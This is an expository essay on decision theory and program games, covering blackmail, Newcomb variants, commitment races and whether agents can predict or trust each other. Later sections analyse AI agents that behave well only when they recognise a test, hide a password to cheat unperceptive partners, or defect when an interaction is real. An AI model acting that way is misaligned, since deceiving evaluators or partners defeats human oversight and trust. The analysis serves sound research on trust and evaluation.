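Neal's treatment of Newcomb's problem suggests a causal argument for refusing as well. If a predictor works by simulating someone's thoughts, that person can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulation, and the simulation's choice affects what the predictor does. Suppose the AI thinks it is equally likely to be either. Refusing saves the real AI $100 million if the AI making the choice is the simulation, and costs an extra $50 million if it is real, so refusing is better on average. This argument doesn't apply to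 a researcher who predicts the AI's response by some other method, such as proving things about its code.

An AI that reasons causally would commit itself to refusing if it could do so before the researcher obtained its code, but afterwards it may be too late. In a variant called *retro blackmail*, the researcher has the AI's original code, and the AI can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. A causal reasoner thinks that rewriting itself can't affect a prediction based on the old code. If it expects to face the virus anyway, a rewrite that makes it refuse would cost it another $50 million, so it might pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein therefore think that choosing a policy is not enough. The AI must also recognise that its decision and the researcher's prediction depend on the same algorithm, which Nesov called ambient control.

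Evidential decision theorists refused to buy the boxes, but Soares and Fallenstein show that a predictor can exploit them too. Suppose there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the AI $150 million, and a researcher knows whether there is one. The researcher sends a letter asking the AI for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The researcher explains all this in the letter. An evidential reasoner pays because paying is a sign that there is no scandal, even though it can't prevent one. An AI with this policy loses about $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for an AI that refuses.

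### When the threatener predicts badly

These arguments for refusing assume that the threatener is good at predicting whether the victim will give in. A mugger may never have considered this, so a policy of refusing may not deter him, and a victim who refuses may get stabbed.

We can estimate how accurate the threatener has to be. Suppose the researcher predicts correctly with the same probability whether the AI would pay or refuse, and threatens it only after predicting that it would pay. In millions of dollars, the average losses are:

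| Predictions that are correct | AI that pays loses | AI that refuses loses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0 |
| 90% | 90 | 15 |
| 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 50 | 75 |

Refusing is better whenever the researcher is right more than 60% of the time. In general, if the threatener demands *D* and would otherwise do harm *L*, refusing is better when the threatener's accuracy is above *L*/(*L* + *D*). If a mugger wants $100 and threatens an injury that the victim would pay $100,000 to avoid, refusing is better only if the mugger is right more than 99.9% of the time. Refusing every threat is therefore a poor rule for someone being mugged, even if it is a good one for a program whose code the blackmailer has read.

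The table also shows that an agent that refuses is safer if others can predict it. It loses $75 million on average when predictions are 50% accurate and nothing when they are 100% accurate. An agent that pays does worse as predictions improve.

A threatener who can't tell which victims would pay has to threaten all of them or none. The virus would also cost the researcher $150 million if it went off, so releasing it is profitable on average only if more than 60% of possible victims would pay. One agent therefore can't protect itself by refusing, but if enough agents refuse, even those that would have paid are safe.

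### Hiding and refusing

A predictor whose interests oppose an agent's has a motive to harm it, but also needs a way to do so. The perfect noughts-and-crosses player can't be beaten even by an opponent who predicts every move. The hider and the startup partner are vulnerable because they depend on keeping a number or a password secret, and because the secret is worth more than the effort of discovering it. They are safe if others can't predict that particular choice.

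Others can exploit an agent that gives in to threats, even if it has no secrets, because they know they will gain by mistreating it. PrudentBot took advantage of unconditional cooperators in the same way. Being less predictable would give an agent that gives in to threats some protection, but it would do better to refuse predictably.

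## When does the predictable agent gain the upper hand?

Refusing predictably works because the blackmailer adapts to the victim's policy. The same can happen where nobody makes a threat, and the player who does the predicting may then end up with the smaller share. Kovařík and colleagues show this with a *commitment game*, in which Row may be able to simulate Column. Row's payoff comes first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
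|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Left is better for Column whatever Row does. Row can work this out and plays Down, so Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. This is the game's only equilibrium.

Now suppose Row can simulate Column for free, and Column expects this. If Column plays Left, Row sees it and plays Down, so Column gets 1. If Column plays Right, Down would earn Row nothing, so Row plays Up and Column gets 2. Column therefore plays Right, and Row gets only 1.

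In the ordinary game, Column could promise to play Right, but Row would not believe it, because Column does better with Left once Row has chosen Up. Simulation lets Row check the promise, which makes Column the leader and Row the follower, as if Column had moved first, even if they act simultaneously.

Simulating is optional, so there is still an equilibrium where Row plays Down without simulating and Column plays Left. This equilibrium is fragile when simulation is free, because simulating never earns Row less than playing Down, and it earns more if Column plays Right by mistake. Row therefore has a reason to simulate, and if Row does, Column should play Right on purpose. If someone paid Row to simulate, the old equilibrium would disappear.

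A small penalty for simulating doesn't solve Row's problem either. If the penalty is 0.1, there is an equilibrium where Row simulates half the time and otherwise plays Up, and Column plays Left 5% of the time. Column averages 2 and Row averages 0.95. Row would be better off if everyone knew that Row couldn't simulate.

Leading doesn't always help, as the hider in the guessing game found. But it can't hurt in a game that has an equilibrium in pure strategies, provided the follower never has two equally good responses. The leader can commit to their part of that equilibrium, and the follower will then play the other part. The leader will choose a different action only if it earns more. The guessing game has no such equilibrium, because the hider has to randomise.

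Some games, such as Chicken, have several pure equilibria. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. There are two pure equilibria, one favouring each driver. Kovařík and colleagues point out that paying one driver to simulate the other leaves only the equilibrium where the simulator swerves. This hurts the simulator if the other driver would otherwise have swerved. Simulation can help the simulator in Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. In the mixed equilibrium, they choose at random and often end up apart. A simulator can see where the other is going and join them, which is better for the simulator on average even though they always go to the other's favourite event.

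### Writing down a nine

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game from Slepnev in which the better predictor does much worse. A human and an AI agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars; otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent follows updateless decision theory and can simulate the human completely. The human knows little about how the agent works but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. The human decides that the agent will foresee a 9 and settle for the remaining dollar, so the human writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

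(The human stops at 9 because a 10 would leave the agent with nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0.)

If neither side could predict the other, any two numbers adding up to 10 would be an equilibrium, so 5 and 5 would be as stable as 9 and 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that more predictive power can harm an agent, and suggest that ignorance gives the human something like an "epistemic high ground".

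The human's advantage is a case of ambient control. The human's choice determines what the agent's simulation will show, and the agent's answer follows from that. The agent has no similar influence over the human. It could write 9 too, but the human can't simulate the agent and wouldn't find out in time. The human is acting on a general belief about good predictors and would write 9 whatever this one was going to do.

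That belief has to be correct, because if the agent always writes 5, a human who writes 9 gets nothing. To foresee the agent's 1, the human only needs to know one general fact about the agent. In the discussion of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, one reader objects that correctly foreseeing the 1 makes the human a perfect predictor too. But a beginner at chess can be sure that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen without being able to predict the rest of the game.

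The agent's predictions don't have to be perfect. Suppose it foresees a 9 with probability *p* and otherwise writes 5. Writing 9 earns the human 9*p* on average, and writing 5 earns 5 for certain, so 9 is better if *p* is above 5/9, or about 56%.

Newcomb's problem has a similar version, in which the player can simulate the predictor but the predictor is too weak to simulate the player. The player works out what the predictor has concluded, and so knows what is in the boxes. Taking both then earns $1,000 more, so the player takes both. Even without a simulation, the predictor can infer that a player who knows the prediction will take both boxes, so it leaves the second box empty and the player gets $1,000. A player who was sure to take only the second box, whatever the calculation showed, would have got $1,000,000.

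### The power to bind oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that bargainers can strengthen their position by visibly giving up some of their options. A driver in Chicken who throws the steering wheel out the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to.

This applies to the demand game too, because a move works as a commitment if the other side knows it before choosing. Some readers of the post on the Prisoner's Dilemma variant doubt this because the human binds nobody and simply makes a move, but the human could get the same result by writing 9, showing it to the agent and leaving the room.

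Schelling's bargainers need some way to bind themselves and to prove that they have done so. A simulable player needs neither, because the simulator already knows what it will do, but it can't bluff. If the human planned to demand 9 but would lose their nerve and write 5, the agent would foresee the 5 and write 5 as well. The human gets $9 only if they really will write 9, just as Parfit's hitchhiker gets a ride only if they really will pay. But the hitchhiker's visible commitment would make both parties better off, while the human's only takes $4 from the agent compared with an even split.

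### Making greed unprofitable

The human's plan works because the agent, like Row in the commitment game, picks the best response to whatever it predicts. A simulator with a policy of sometimes rejecting bad deals might do better.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, works out a policy for the responder in a game where a proposer suggests how to divide $10. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who reasons causally accepts $1, since that is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers $1. But if the proposer can simulate the responder and simply makes the most profitable offer, a responder who rejects everything below $9 will get $9, and so becomes the leader despite moving second.

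If both sides think this way, each will try to set the policy that the other has to accept. Yudkowsky calls this "precommitment warfare" and suggests a way to avoid it. Suppose the responder thinks $5 is fair. Accepting every lower offer would invite low offers, but rejecting them all would leave both with nothing whenever their ideas of fairness differed by even a cent. So the responder accepts a lower offer *q* with a probability slightly below 5/(10 − *q*). The proposer keeps 10 − *q* if the offer is accepted, and so averages slightly less than $5.

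In Yudkowsky's example, the responder raises this fraction to the power 1.01. The table compares the results with real people's acceptance rates in an experiment he cites.

| Offer | Policy accepts | Proposer averages | Responder averages | People accept | Proposer averages with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
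| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 20% | $1.80 |

The proposer can't gain by offering less than $5, but the responder still accepts even the worst offer more than half the time.

People are much harsher on low offers. Yudkowsky thinks this may make sense when some responders are soft. Suppose most responders accept $3 with probability 70%, which earns the proposer $4.90 on average, but a few soft ones accept it with probability 90%, which earns $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is soft, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better by offering $3 than $5. The other responders would have to refuse $3 more often to make $5 the better offer. People are also far more likely to accept $2 if they know the experimenter has forbidden the proposer to offer more.

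The same policy would work in the demand game. If the agent foresees a 9, it can write 1 with a probability just under 5/9 and otherwise write a higher number, so that neither player gets paid. Writing 9 then earns the human just under $5 on average. This has the same effect as making the agent a worse predictor, since writing 9 also stopped being profitable when the agent's accuracy fell to 5/9.

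But the policy deters only people who know about it. Slepnev's human can't read the agent and writes 9 anyway, so the agent averages about 55 cents instead of $1. The agent gains overall only if enough of the people it meets know the policy and write 5 instead. If everyone else writes 9, a little over 10% is enough. An agent that always refused would need more than 20%.

The agent also has to decide what counts as a demand. Yudkowsky considers a robot programmed to reject anything below $9. Giving it $9 every time would reward whoever built it, so a proposer should offer it $9 with at most 55% probability. A field that yields a disappointing harvest is different because nobody designed it to extract a concession, and the farmer would gain nothing by leaving the grain to rot. An agent that can't distinguish robots from fields will either reward people for building such robots or refuse harvests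 worth taking.

### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

If a used car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer in town, a sale would create $3,000 in gains to divide, and they may honestly disagree about how.

Yudkowsky gave an earlier answer, without the probabilities, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Suppose two programs that can read each other's code will play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. One proposes to defect in one round while the other cooperates throughout, which would give the proposer 14 and the other 9. The other should refuse, because if it accepts, everyone who reads its code will propose the same thing.

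But suppose the proposer sincerely believes that 13 for itself and 11 for the other is fair. The other could still accept a deal that gives the proposer 11 and itself 10. Both do better than they would without a deal, and the proposer gets less than the 12 it would have got from equal shares. So a proposer gains nothing by exaggerating what it considers fair. In general, Yudkowsky recommends accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would from a fair one.

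One reader suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each side gets what the other considers fair for it. In this example, the proposer would get 12 and the other program 11. Another reader objected that each side's idea of fairness would then affect only the other's payoff, so either could cut the other's share without losing anything itself. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a side that gives the other less also loses something. Some waste may be unavoidable, because Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining method can always avoid waste and also give nobody a reason to lie about their preferences.

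*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalized the 2013 idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. The paper takes these sets as given. When Yudkowsky wrote about the ultimatum game, nobody had derived either the fair division or the policy of gradual refusal from a more basic theory of rational choice.

### Racing to commit

If the predictable side can get $9 out of $10, both sides will want to be the predictable one. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worries about agents that look only at the expected consequences of each action and don't care how their situation came about. Such agents will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will themselves give in to any credible threat, so each wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to.

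"Before" here refers to how much an agent has worked out about the others when it commits, not to clock time, because an agent can be bound only by commitments it knows about. An agent that thinks for longer might choose a wiser commitment, but it might also discover that another agent has already demanded $9. All of them would be better off if everyone thought first, but each has a reason to commit early, while it knows least about the others.

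Two drivers playing chicken will crash if they throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. Kokotajlo gives a similar example, in which two AI systems each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks that bullying means demanding more than the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the two systems meet years later, they end up at war.

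The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky standards often agree, but not always. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $10, and Ben has no use for more than $5. The Nash split maximizes the product of their gains, so each gets $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky split gives each the same fraction of the most they could have got. That maximum is $10 for Ann and $5 for Ben, so Ann gets $6.67 and Ben gets $3.33. If Ann has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky split and Ben to the Nash split, they demand $11.67 between them and get nothing, even though neither was trying to cheat the other.

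Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent agents would foresee this and commit to something more sensible. He replies that the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough. Another objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats, but people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas a program can do it by changing its own code. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, toddlers can't make such threats binding. He thinks commitment races might be a serious problem, but he isn't certain.

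Gradual refusal removes much of the reason to race to commit first. If Ben follows it, he accepts $3.33 with a probability just under 75%, whether Ann made her demand yesterday or ten years ago. She averages a little less than $5, so she gains nothing by committing early. Even if she has already committed, they usually reach a deal.

This works if Ann takes Ben's policy into account. But she may have fixed her demand before she knew anything about him, expecting to meet mostly people who give in. She has the same reason to ignore his policy as he has to ignore her demand, since whoever adapts will get less. If both refuse to adapt, they lose part of the money every time they meet. The loss is small when they are dividing $10 and have similar ideas of fairness, but it could be much larger if a failed deal means war.

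An agent might also avoid being led by not simulating the other side. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an artificial superintelligence could hold off on simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Slepnev's agent would have done better this way if the human had known about it and written 5. Four days after publishing the proposal, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in it, and now claims only that the scheme could prevent a disaster if both sides race and their demands overlap a little.

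## Why is an agent that cannot be predicted hard to trust?

A lender who can't work out whether a borrower will repay has only the borrower's promise to rely on, and a swindler would make the same promise. An agent can put its partners in this position if it has much more computing power than they do, can change its behaviour without their noticing, or can recognise when they are testing it. Even if the agent would keep its promise, they can't find that out beforehand.

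### When a stronger agent does worse

In 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem that he called *agent simulates predictor*, in which the player can simulate the predictor. The player's extra computing power costs it $999,000, because the predictor can tell that a player who knows what is in the boxes will take both.

Slepnev's formal version from 2011 shows how little the predictor needs to know. The agent reads all proofs up to some very large length and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. The predictor reads only much shorter proofs, but it has one extra axiom, which states that the agent's own axioms are consistent. It can then reason as follows:

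1. The predictor's calculation is short by the agent's standards, so the agent will find a proof that the second box holds some amount *X*.
2. The agent will therefore also prove that taking one box yields *X* and taking both yields *X* + 1,000.
3. Suppose the agent takes one box anyway. It must have found a proof that doing so yields at least *X* + 1,000, although it has also proved that doing so yields *X*. Its axioms would then imply that it doesn't take one box. They would also imply that it does, because a proof can simply trace the program's steps.
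4. Consistent axioms can't imply both, so the agent takes both boxes.

The predictor never finds out what the agent's long search would turn up, and doesn't need to.

The agent could have decided by a much shorter argument. If it settles on one box for reasons the predictor can follow, the predictor will fill the second box, and if it settles on both, the predictor won't. A predictor with little computing power can check this argument line by line, but if the decision depends on the result of an enormous calculation, the predictor can only estimate what an agent that runs such a calculation is likely to do with the result.

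A lender has the same difficulty with a borrower who says, "On 1 June I'll work out everything you believe about me and do whatever is best given that." The lender can't do the calculation but can guess that the borrower won't repay, because by June the borrower will already have the money. A borrower who says "I'll repay on 1 June" and never reconsiders is much easier to check.

Strictly speaking, Drescher's predictor foresees the powerful agent correctly, but the agent can no longer get anyone to predict that it will cooperate. Even if it finished its simulation and then took one box out of loyalty, a predictor that fills the second box only when it can verify this choice in advance would still leave that box empty.

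### Doing the opposite of a prediction

An agent that can run its predictor can also do the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose a predictor is supposed to work on every program. A program could run the predictor on itself and then do the opposite, defecting if the answer is "cooperate" and cooperating if the answer is "defect". The predictor must either be wrong about this program or never answer. Logicians call this a *diagonal argument*, and Alan Turing used one to show that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

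An agent can defy predictions without free will or chance. A lamp wired to switch on when someone types "off", and off when someone types "on", is completely deterministic, yet it makes every prediction typed into it false. The philosopher Jenann Ismael argues in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) that determinism alone doesn't stop a machine from doing this, even if the machine would have to be sophisticated before we would say it intends to.

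Nesov points out that if a predictor asserts only what it can prove, it can't make a false prediction about a program that would defy it, so it may make no prediction. This protects an agent from a thief, but partners need predictions too. DupocBot defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. It can't prove this about a program that would defy it, so it defects. The program then gets 1 at best, whereas two DupocBots get 3 each.

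Two FairBots predict each other correctly in the Prisoner's Dilemma because neither is trying to prove the other wrong, and neither has a reason to. Some people conclude that two agents can never predict each other, since each could defy the other's prediction. That argument works only if at least one of them would actually do so, as the hider in the guessing game has a strong reason to.

An agent also needs computing power to defy a prediction, because it has to work out the prediction before it acts. Drescher's agent has enough, but doing the opposite of what the predictor expects would earn it nothing extra, because the predictor won't expect it to take one box.

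### Can a powerful agent make itself readable?

Nesov suggested defiance as a remedy. The predictor fills the second box only if it can prove that the agent will take one box. Early in its reasoning, the agent follows a rule that if it proves the predictor expects one box, it takes both. The predictor expects one box only when the agent will take one, so the rule is never triggered as long as both reason soundly. But it stops the agent from proving early on that the predictor expects one box. The agent may still prove that if it takes one box, the predictor will have expected it to. It acts on that proof at once, without simulating the predictor, so its reasoning may be short enough for the predictor to follow.

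Slepnev asked whether the predictor wouldn't simply expect the agent to take both boxes. Nesov replied that the agent decides before it has done enough work to simulate the predictor. Wei Dai raised the harder question of how the agent would know which parts of the world are predictors whose conclusions it should avoid working out. Nesov tentatively answered that an agent might do well to keep many kinds of facts unpredictable except on an assumption about its own choice. He did not prove that the agent and the predictor would both settle on one box, and listed that as an open problem.

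LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists other attempts, including Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. Demski's agent thinks briefly, then chooses a policy for using whatever it works out later. If it chooses before it could have simulated the predictor, it can see that a policy of taking one box pays better, and the predictor can reproduce its reasoning up to that point. But the agent has to judge how early to choose, and the weaker the predictor, the earlier it must choose. It also gives up the chance to learn something that would have changed its mind. Agents in a commitment race have the same problem, since they too gain by deciding while they know little.

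Stronger axioms may help where more computing power doesn't. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* analyzes two cases using imaginary devices that can tell whether a proof exists. In one, the agent's axioms are strong enough to show that the predictor is always right, so the agent proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and takes it. In the other, the predictor has the stronger axioms. The agent can work out the prediction but can't show that it must be correct, so it treats the prediction as fixed and takes both boxes. The agent has to understand why the predictor is reliable to see that the prediction will match its choice.

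### Is the problem fair?

No agent can do well in every possible problem, because someone could always design one that punishes its way of thinking. For example, a predictor might reward only agents that decide by picking the first option in alphabetical order. Yudkowsky and Soares regard Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor cares only about what the agent chooses, not how it reaches that choice.

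In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, Chris Leong (2018) doubts that this defence covers Drescher's version. Two agents might both take one box, but one decides quickly and the other decides after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. The first gets $1,000,000, and the second may get nothing.

The replies to Leong disagree. One contributor had defined three classes of fair problems, all basically equivalent, and found that Drescher's problem fits none of them. Another imagines a long series of such problems, with the agent and predictor in each able to see what happened in all the earlier ones. The predictor would eventually learn from an agent's record that it takes one box, however complicated its reasoning, so only its choices would matter. A third thinks a problem is fair if it captures something about real life, and that this one captures bargaining. This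 contributor mentions the game in which a human writes down 9 and a powerful predictor settles for 1. (The contributor also claims to have devised that game, which Soares and Fallenstein credited to Slepnev.)

The unfairness may not matter much to an agent that wants others to trust it. A partner who can't follow the agent's calculations has to judge it by how it seems to think or by what it has done before. Strangers who meet only once have no record to go on, so the partner can judge the agent only by how it seems to think.

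Nate Soares has argued that agents that reason as he and Yudkowsky recommend cooperate only when the other side's decision depends on whether they really will, and not out of friendliness. Suppose some people have locked up a powerful agent and consider freeing it in return for half of everything it goes on to make. After examining it, they estimate a 50% chance that it will keep the bargain, and decide that an expected quarter of the total is worth having. They can't tell whether the agent will betray them and would free it either way, so it has no reason to give up half of what it makes.

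Soares thinks such an agent has a strong incentive to make itself readable, but an even stronger one to seem readable while hiding something. It might keep a password in some obscure part of its mind, cooperate with partners perceptive enough to find it, and cheat everyone else.

### A change nobody can see

Duclaux and colleagues proved in November 2026 that hidden differences of this kind can undo everything that programs gain by reading each other. In their model, each program receives a list of probabilities for which program the other player has submitted. This signal may or may not identify the other program.

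A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program *p* the player might submit, any signal *s* that *p* might receive, and any action *a* in the base game, there is another program that produces the same signal for the other side as *p* does and takes action *a* when it receives *s*.

The theorem states that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the program game's pure equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. The proof is short:

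1. Suppose Row's and Column's programs are in equilibrium, and that they play actions *a* and *b*.
2. Let *x* be Row's best response to *b*. By assumption, Row has a substitute program that looks the same to Column's program and plays *x* on the signal that Row's program is receiving.
3. If Row submits the substitute, Column's program receives the same signal as before, so it still plays *b*. Row therefore gets the payoff of *x* against *b*, the most that anyone can get against *b*.
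4. In equilibrium, Row can't gain by switching programs. So *a* must already have been a best response to *b*.
5. The same argument for Column shows that *b* is a best response to *a*. The two actions are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the base game.
6. Conversely, take any pure Nash equilibrium of the base game. The players can submit programs that play those actions whatever signal they receive. Neither player can gain by switching, because the other program's action never changes.

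In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. Showing each other more about their programs helps the players only if it helps predict what the programs will do. If a company published all its code except the line that decides whether to keep a bargain, others would still have no reason to trust it. Duclaux and colleagues compare their theorem to the economist Bengt Holmström's 1979 principle that an additional signal can help an employer write a better contract only if it carries information about what the employee did that the results don't already give.

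For a player to have undetectable deviations, each group of programs that look alike must contain at least as many programs as the base game has actions, since the player needs a different substitute for each action. When players can read each other's full code, every program is in its own group, so no player has undetectable deviations and CliqueBot or DupocBot can sustain cooperation.

Steps 1 to 4 use only Row's ability to deviate, so they also apply when Column has no such ability. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row then defects in every pure equilibrium. Column can always get at least 1 by defecting, so Column defects too. One player's ability to deviate is therefore enough to prevent cooperation.

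However, it matters which player can deviate undetectably. In the trust game between Alice and Bobble, only Bobble is tempted to cheat. If Bobble can change its AI without Alice noticing, she doesn't trust it in any pure equilibrium. If instead Alice can read the AI's code without lowering her payoff, and Bobble learns nothing about her, she can hire the AI only if its code cooperates. Bobble then does best to make the AI cooperate. Alice may be able to deviate undetectably, but she gains nothing by doing so, because trusting a cooperative AI is already her best response.

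The theorem covers only equilibria where each player submits one definite program. If Column chose between several programs at random, Row's program might receive any of several signals, and the definition guarantees a substitute that behaves as Row would like on only one of those signals. The proof also assumes that players will use a substitute whenever doing so benefits them. A trustworthy player wouldn't, but the other player would receive the same signal either way and so couldn't tell the difference. Similarly, Parfit's driver couldn't recognize a loyal hitchhiker if nobody could read the hitchhiker's face.

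### Behaving well only under test

Partners who can't read a program can still run it on test cases, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that the program can then deviate undetectably in every case outside the test. A restaurant that recognises the health inspector can keep its kitchen spotless on inspection days and filthy the rest of the year. The inspector's reports may all be accurate, but customers can learn little from them about what they eat. Tests can deter bad behaviour only if the agent can't tell them from the real interaction. Duclaux and colleagues note that this is the concern with *evaluation awareness*, an AI system's ability to notice when someone is testing it.

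We can calculate how much Alice learns from a test that a dishonest AI might recognise. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that the AI would steal her money. She would lose money on average by trusting it, because she gains on average only if that chance is below 20%. She runs one test, which an honest AI always passes and a dishonest AI passes only if it recognises the test.

| How often a thief recognises the test | Chance that an AI that passes is a thief |
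|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 25% of the time | 14% |
| 50% of the time | 25% |
| 90% of the time | 38% |
| Always | 40% |

A pass justifies trusting the AI only if thieves recognise the test less than 37.5% of the time. If they always recognise it, Alice learns nothing, however many times she runs the test. Repeating the test helps if recognition is a matter of luck. For example, if a thief has an independent 50% chance of recognising each test, an AI that passes three in a row has only about an 8% chance of being a thief.

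Even an agent with nothing to hide may act differently outside the test. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives bounds on how well someone who has only watched an agent can predict what it will do in a new setting, assuming the agent is guided by an internal model of the world. The bounds leave a range of possible behaviour that further observation in the old setting cannot narrow. The more features of a situation an agent responds to, the more of them a tester has to reproduce. A clever employee may behave differently depending on who is in the office, for example, while a simple thermostat behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a living room.

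### Not knowing which run is real

Simulating an agent is much more useful when the agent can't tell whether it is in a simulation. This uncertainty gave the blackmailed AI a causal reason to refuse, and *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* uses it to argue for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. If the player is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the second box for the real player, and if the player is real, taking one box costs $1,000. A player who cares only about the real player's winnings should therefore take one box if the chance of being the simulation is more than 1 in 1,001.

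One reader objected that a theory in which choices affect past predictions is no longer causal decision theory. The reply was that no causation runs backwards in time, because the simulated player chooses before the predictor fills the boxes. But this argument doesn't help Drescher's powerful agent, which can be sure it is the real player because the predictor is too weak to simulate it.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, use the same kind of uncertainty to make cooperation possible between two agents. Before acting, the agents watch a simulation of their own situation. The simulated agents do the same, and so on. Each level has a small probability ε of starting no further simulation, so the chain eventually ends. The innermost pair acts without having seen anything, the next pair has seen one outcome, and the real pair has seen them all. All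 the agents care only about the real outcome, but none can tell whether they are real.

This turns out to be equivalent to playing the game over and over. The probability that exactly *n* simulated rounds come before the real one is ε(1 − ε)ⁿ. If a player's strategy and the other's would together earn that player *u*ₙ after *n* rounds, the player expects

Σ ε(1 − ε)ⁿ *u*ₙ.

Economists use the same formula for a player's average payoff in an infinitely repeated game where each round counts 1 − ε times as much as the round before. The agents therefore have the same incentives in both games, so the folk theorems for repeated games also apply here, even though the agents meet only once.

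In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both agents might cooperate until they see a defection and then defect from that point on. An agent that has seen only cooperation has a probability ε of being real, no matter how many rounds it has watched. If it is real and defects, it gets 5. If it is simulated and defects, the next pair up sees this and defects, as does every pair above them, so the real agents get 1 each. Defecting is worth 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε on average, which is no better than the 3 from cooperating as long as ε is at most 1/2. If ε is 0.1, defecting is worth 1.4, and the agents watch nine simulated rounds on average.

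Because the agents watch the same simulation, they can also respond to a defection together, which the three pirates could do only with a shared list of random numbers. But constant defection is also an equilibrium, as in any repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

For this arrangement to work, whoever runs the simulations has to make faithful copies of the agents and ensure that nothing in the copies' surroundings reveals that they are simulated. The copies also have to care about the real outcome instead of what happens in their own round. If both agents could recognise the real interaction, each would defect in it, whatever they had just watched.

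An agent that only sometimes recognises when an interaction is real could still exploit its partner. If it notices half the time and defects only then, while its partner can't tell and keeps cooperating, its average payoff would be 4 and its partner's 1.5, and no simulation would show it defecting.

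## Does private randomness protect an agent or cost it trust?

If an agent makes some of its choices at random, others can read its entire program and learn how likely each action is, but not which one it will take. When Alice paid to simulate Bobble's AI, she learned its exact action, including the result of any random choice. In their follow-up paper, Kovařík and colleagues drop the assumption that simulation reveals these results, because an AI may have a source of randomness that nobody else can predict.

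*Pure-strategy simulation* reveals an agent's exact action, while *mixed-strategy simulation* reveals only the probabilities. Suppose Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors against Alice, and the robot picks each move with probability 1/3. With pure-strategy simulation, Alice sees the move and wins every time. With mixed-strategy simulation, she learns only that all three moves are equally likely, which doesn't help her.

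Randomness stays private only if it happens inside the robot and Alice can't reproduce it. If Bob has three robots that each play only one move, and he rolls a die at home to decide which to send, Alice can use either kind of simulation to find out what the robot in front of her will play. Ordinary software calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value, so anyone who knows that value can work out the draw in advance. A robot that measures physical noise avoids this.

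In zero-sum games, private randomness is all the protection a player needs. Conitzer (2016) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that the best mix to commit to publicly in such a game is also the best mix to play in secret. So in the guessing game with ten numbers, a hider who picks each number with equal probability still averages 0.8 when the guesser knows the method but not the number.

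### How shading ruins the deal

Private randomness does more harm where the players need each other. Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000, which it will use to make a profit of $40,000. It can then split the profit evenly or keep her money. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

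If Alice could pay $2,000 to see the robot's exact action, the game would work as it did with Bobble. The robot would defect 2% of the time, Alice would simulate it four times out of five, and they would average 17.6 and 20.

Now suppose a simulation shows Alice only the probabilities that the robot will cooperate or defect. Bob was going to send a robot that always cooperates, but he realises that Alice is unlikely to walk out over a 1% risk of defection. If the robot cooperates with probability *p*, Alice expects 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 120*p* − 100 from trusting it, and Bob expects 100 − 80*p* if she trusts it.

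| Robot cooperates | Alice expects from trusting it | Minus the cost of simulating | Bob expects if she trusts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| 99% | 18.8 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| 85% | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| 83.3% | 0 | −2 | 33.3 |

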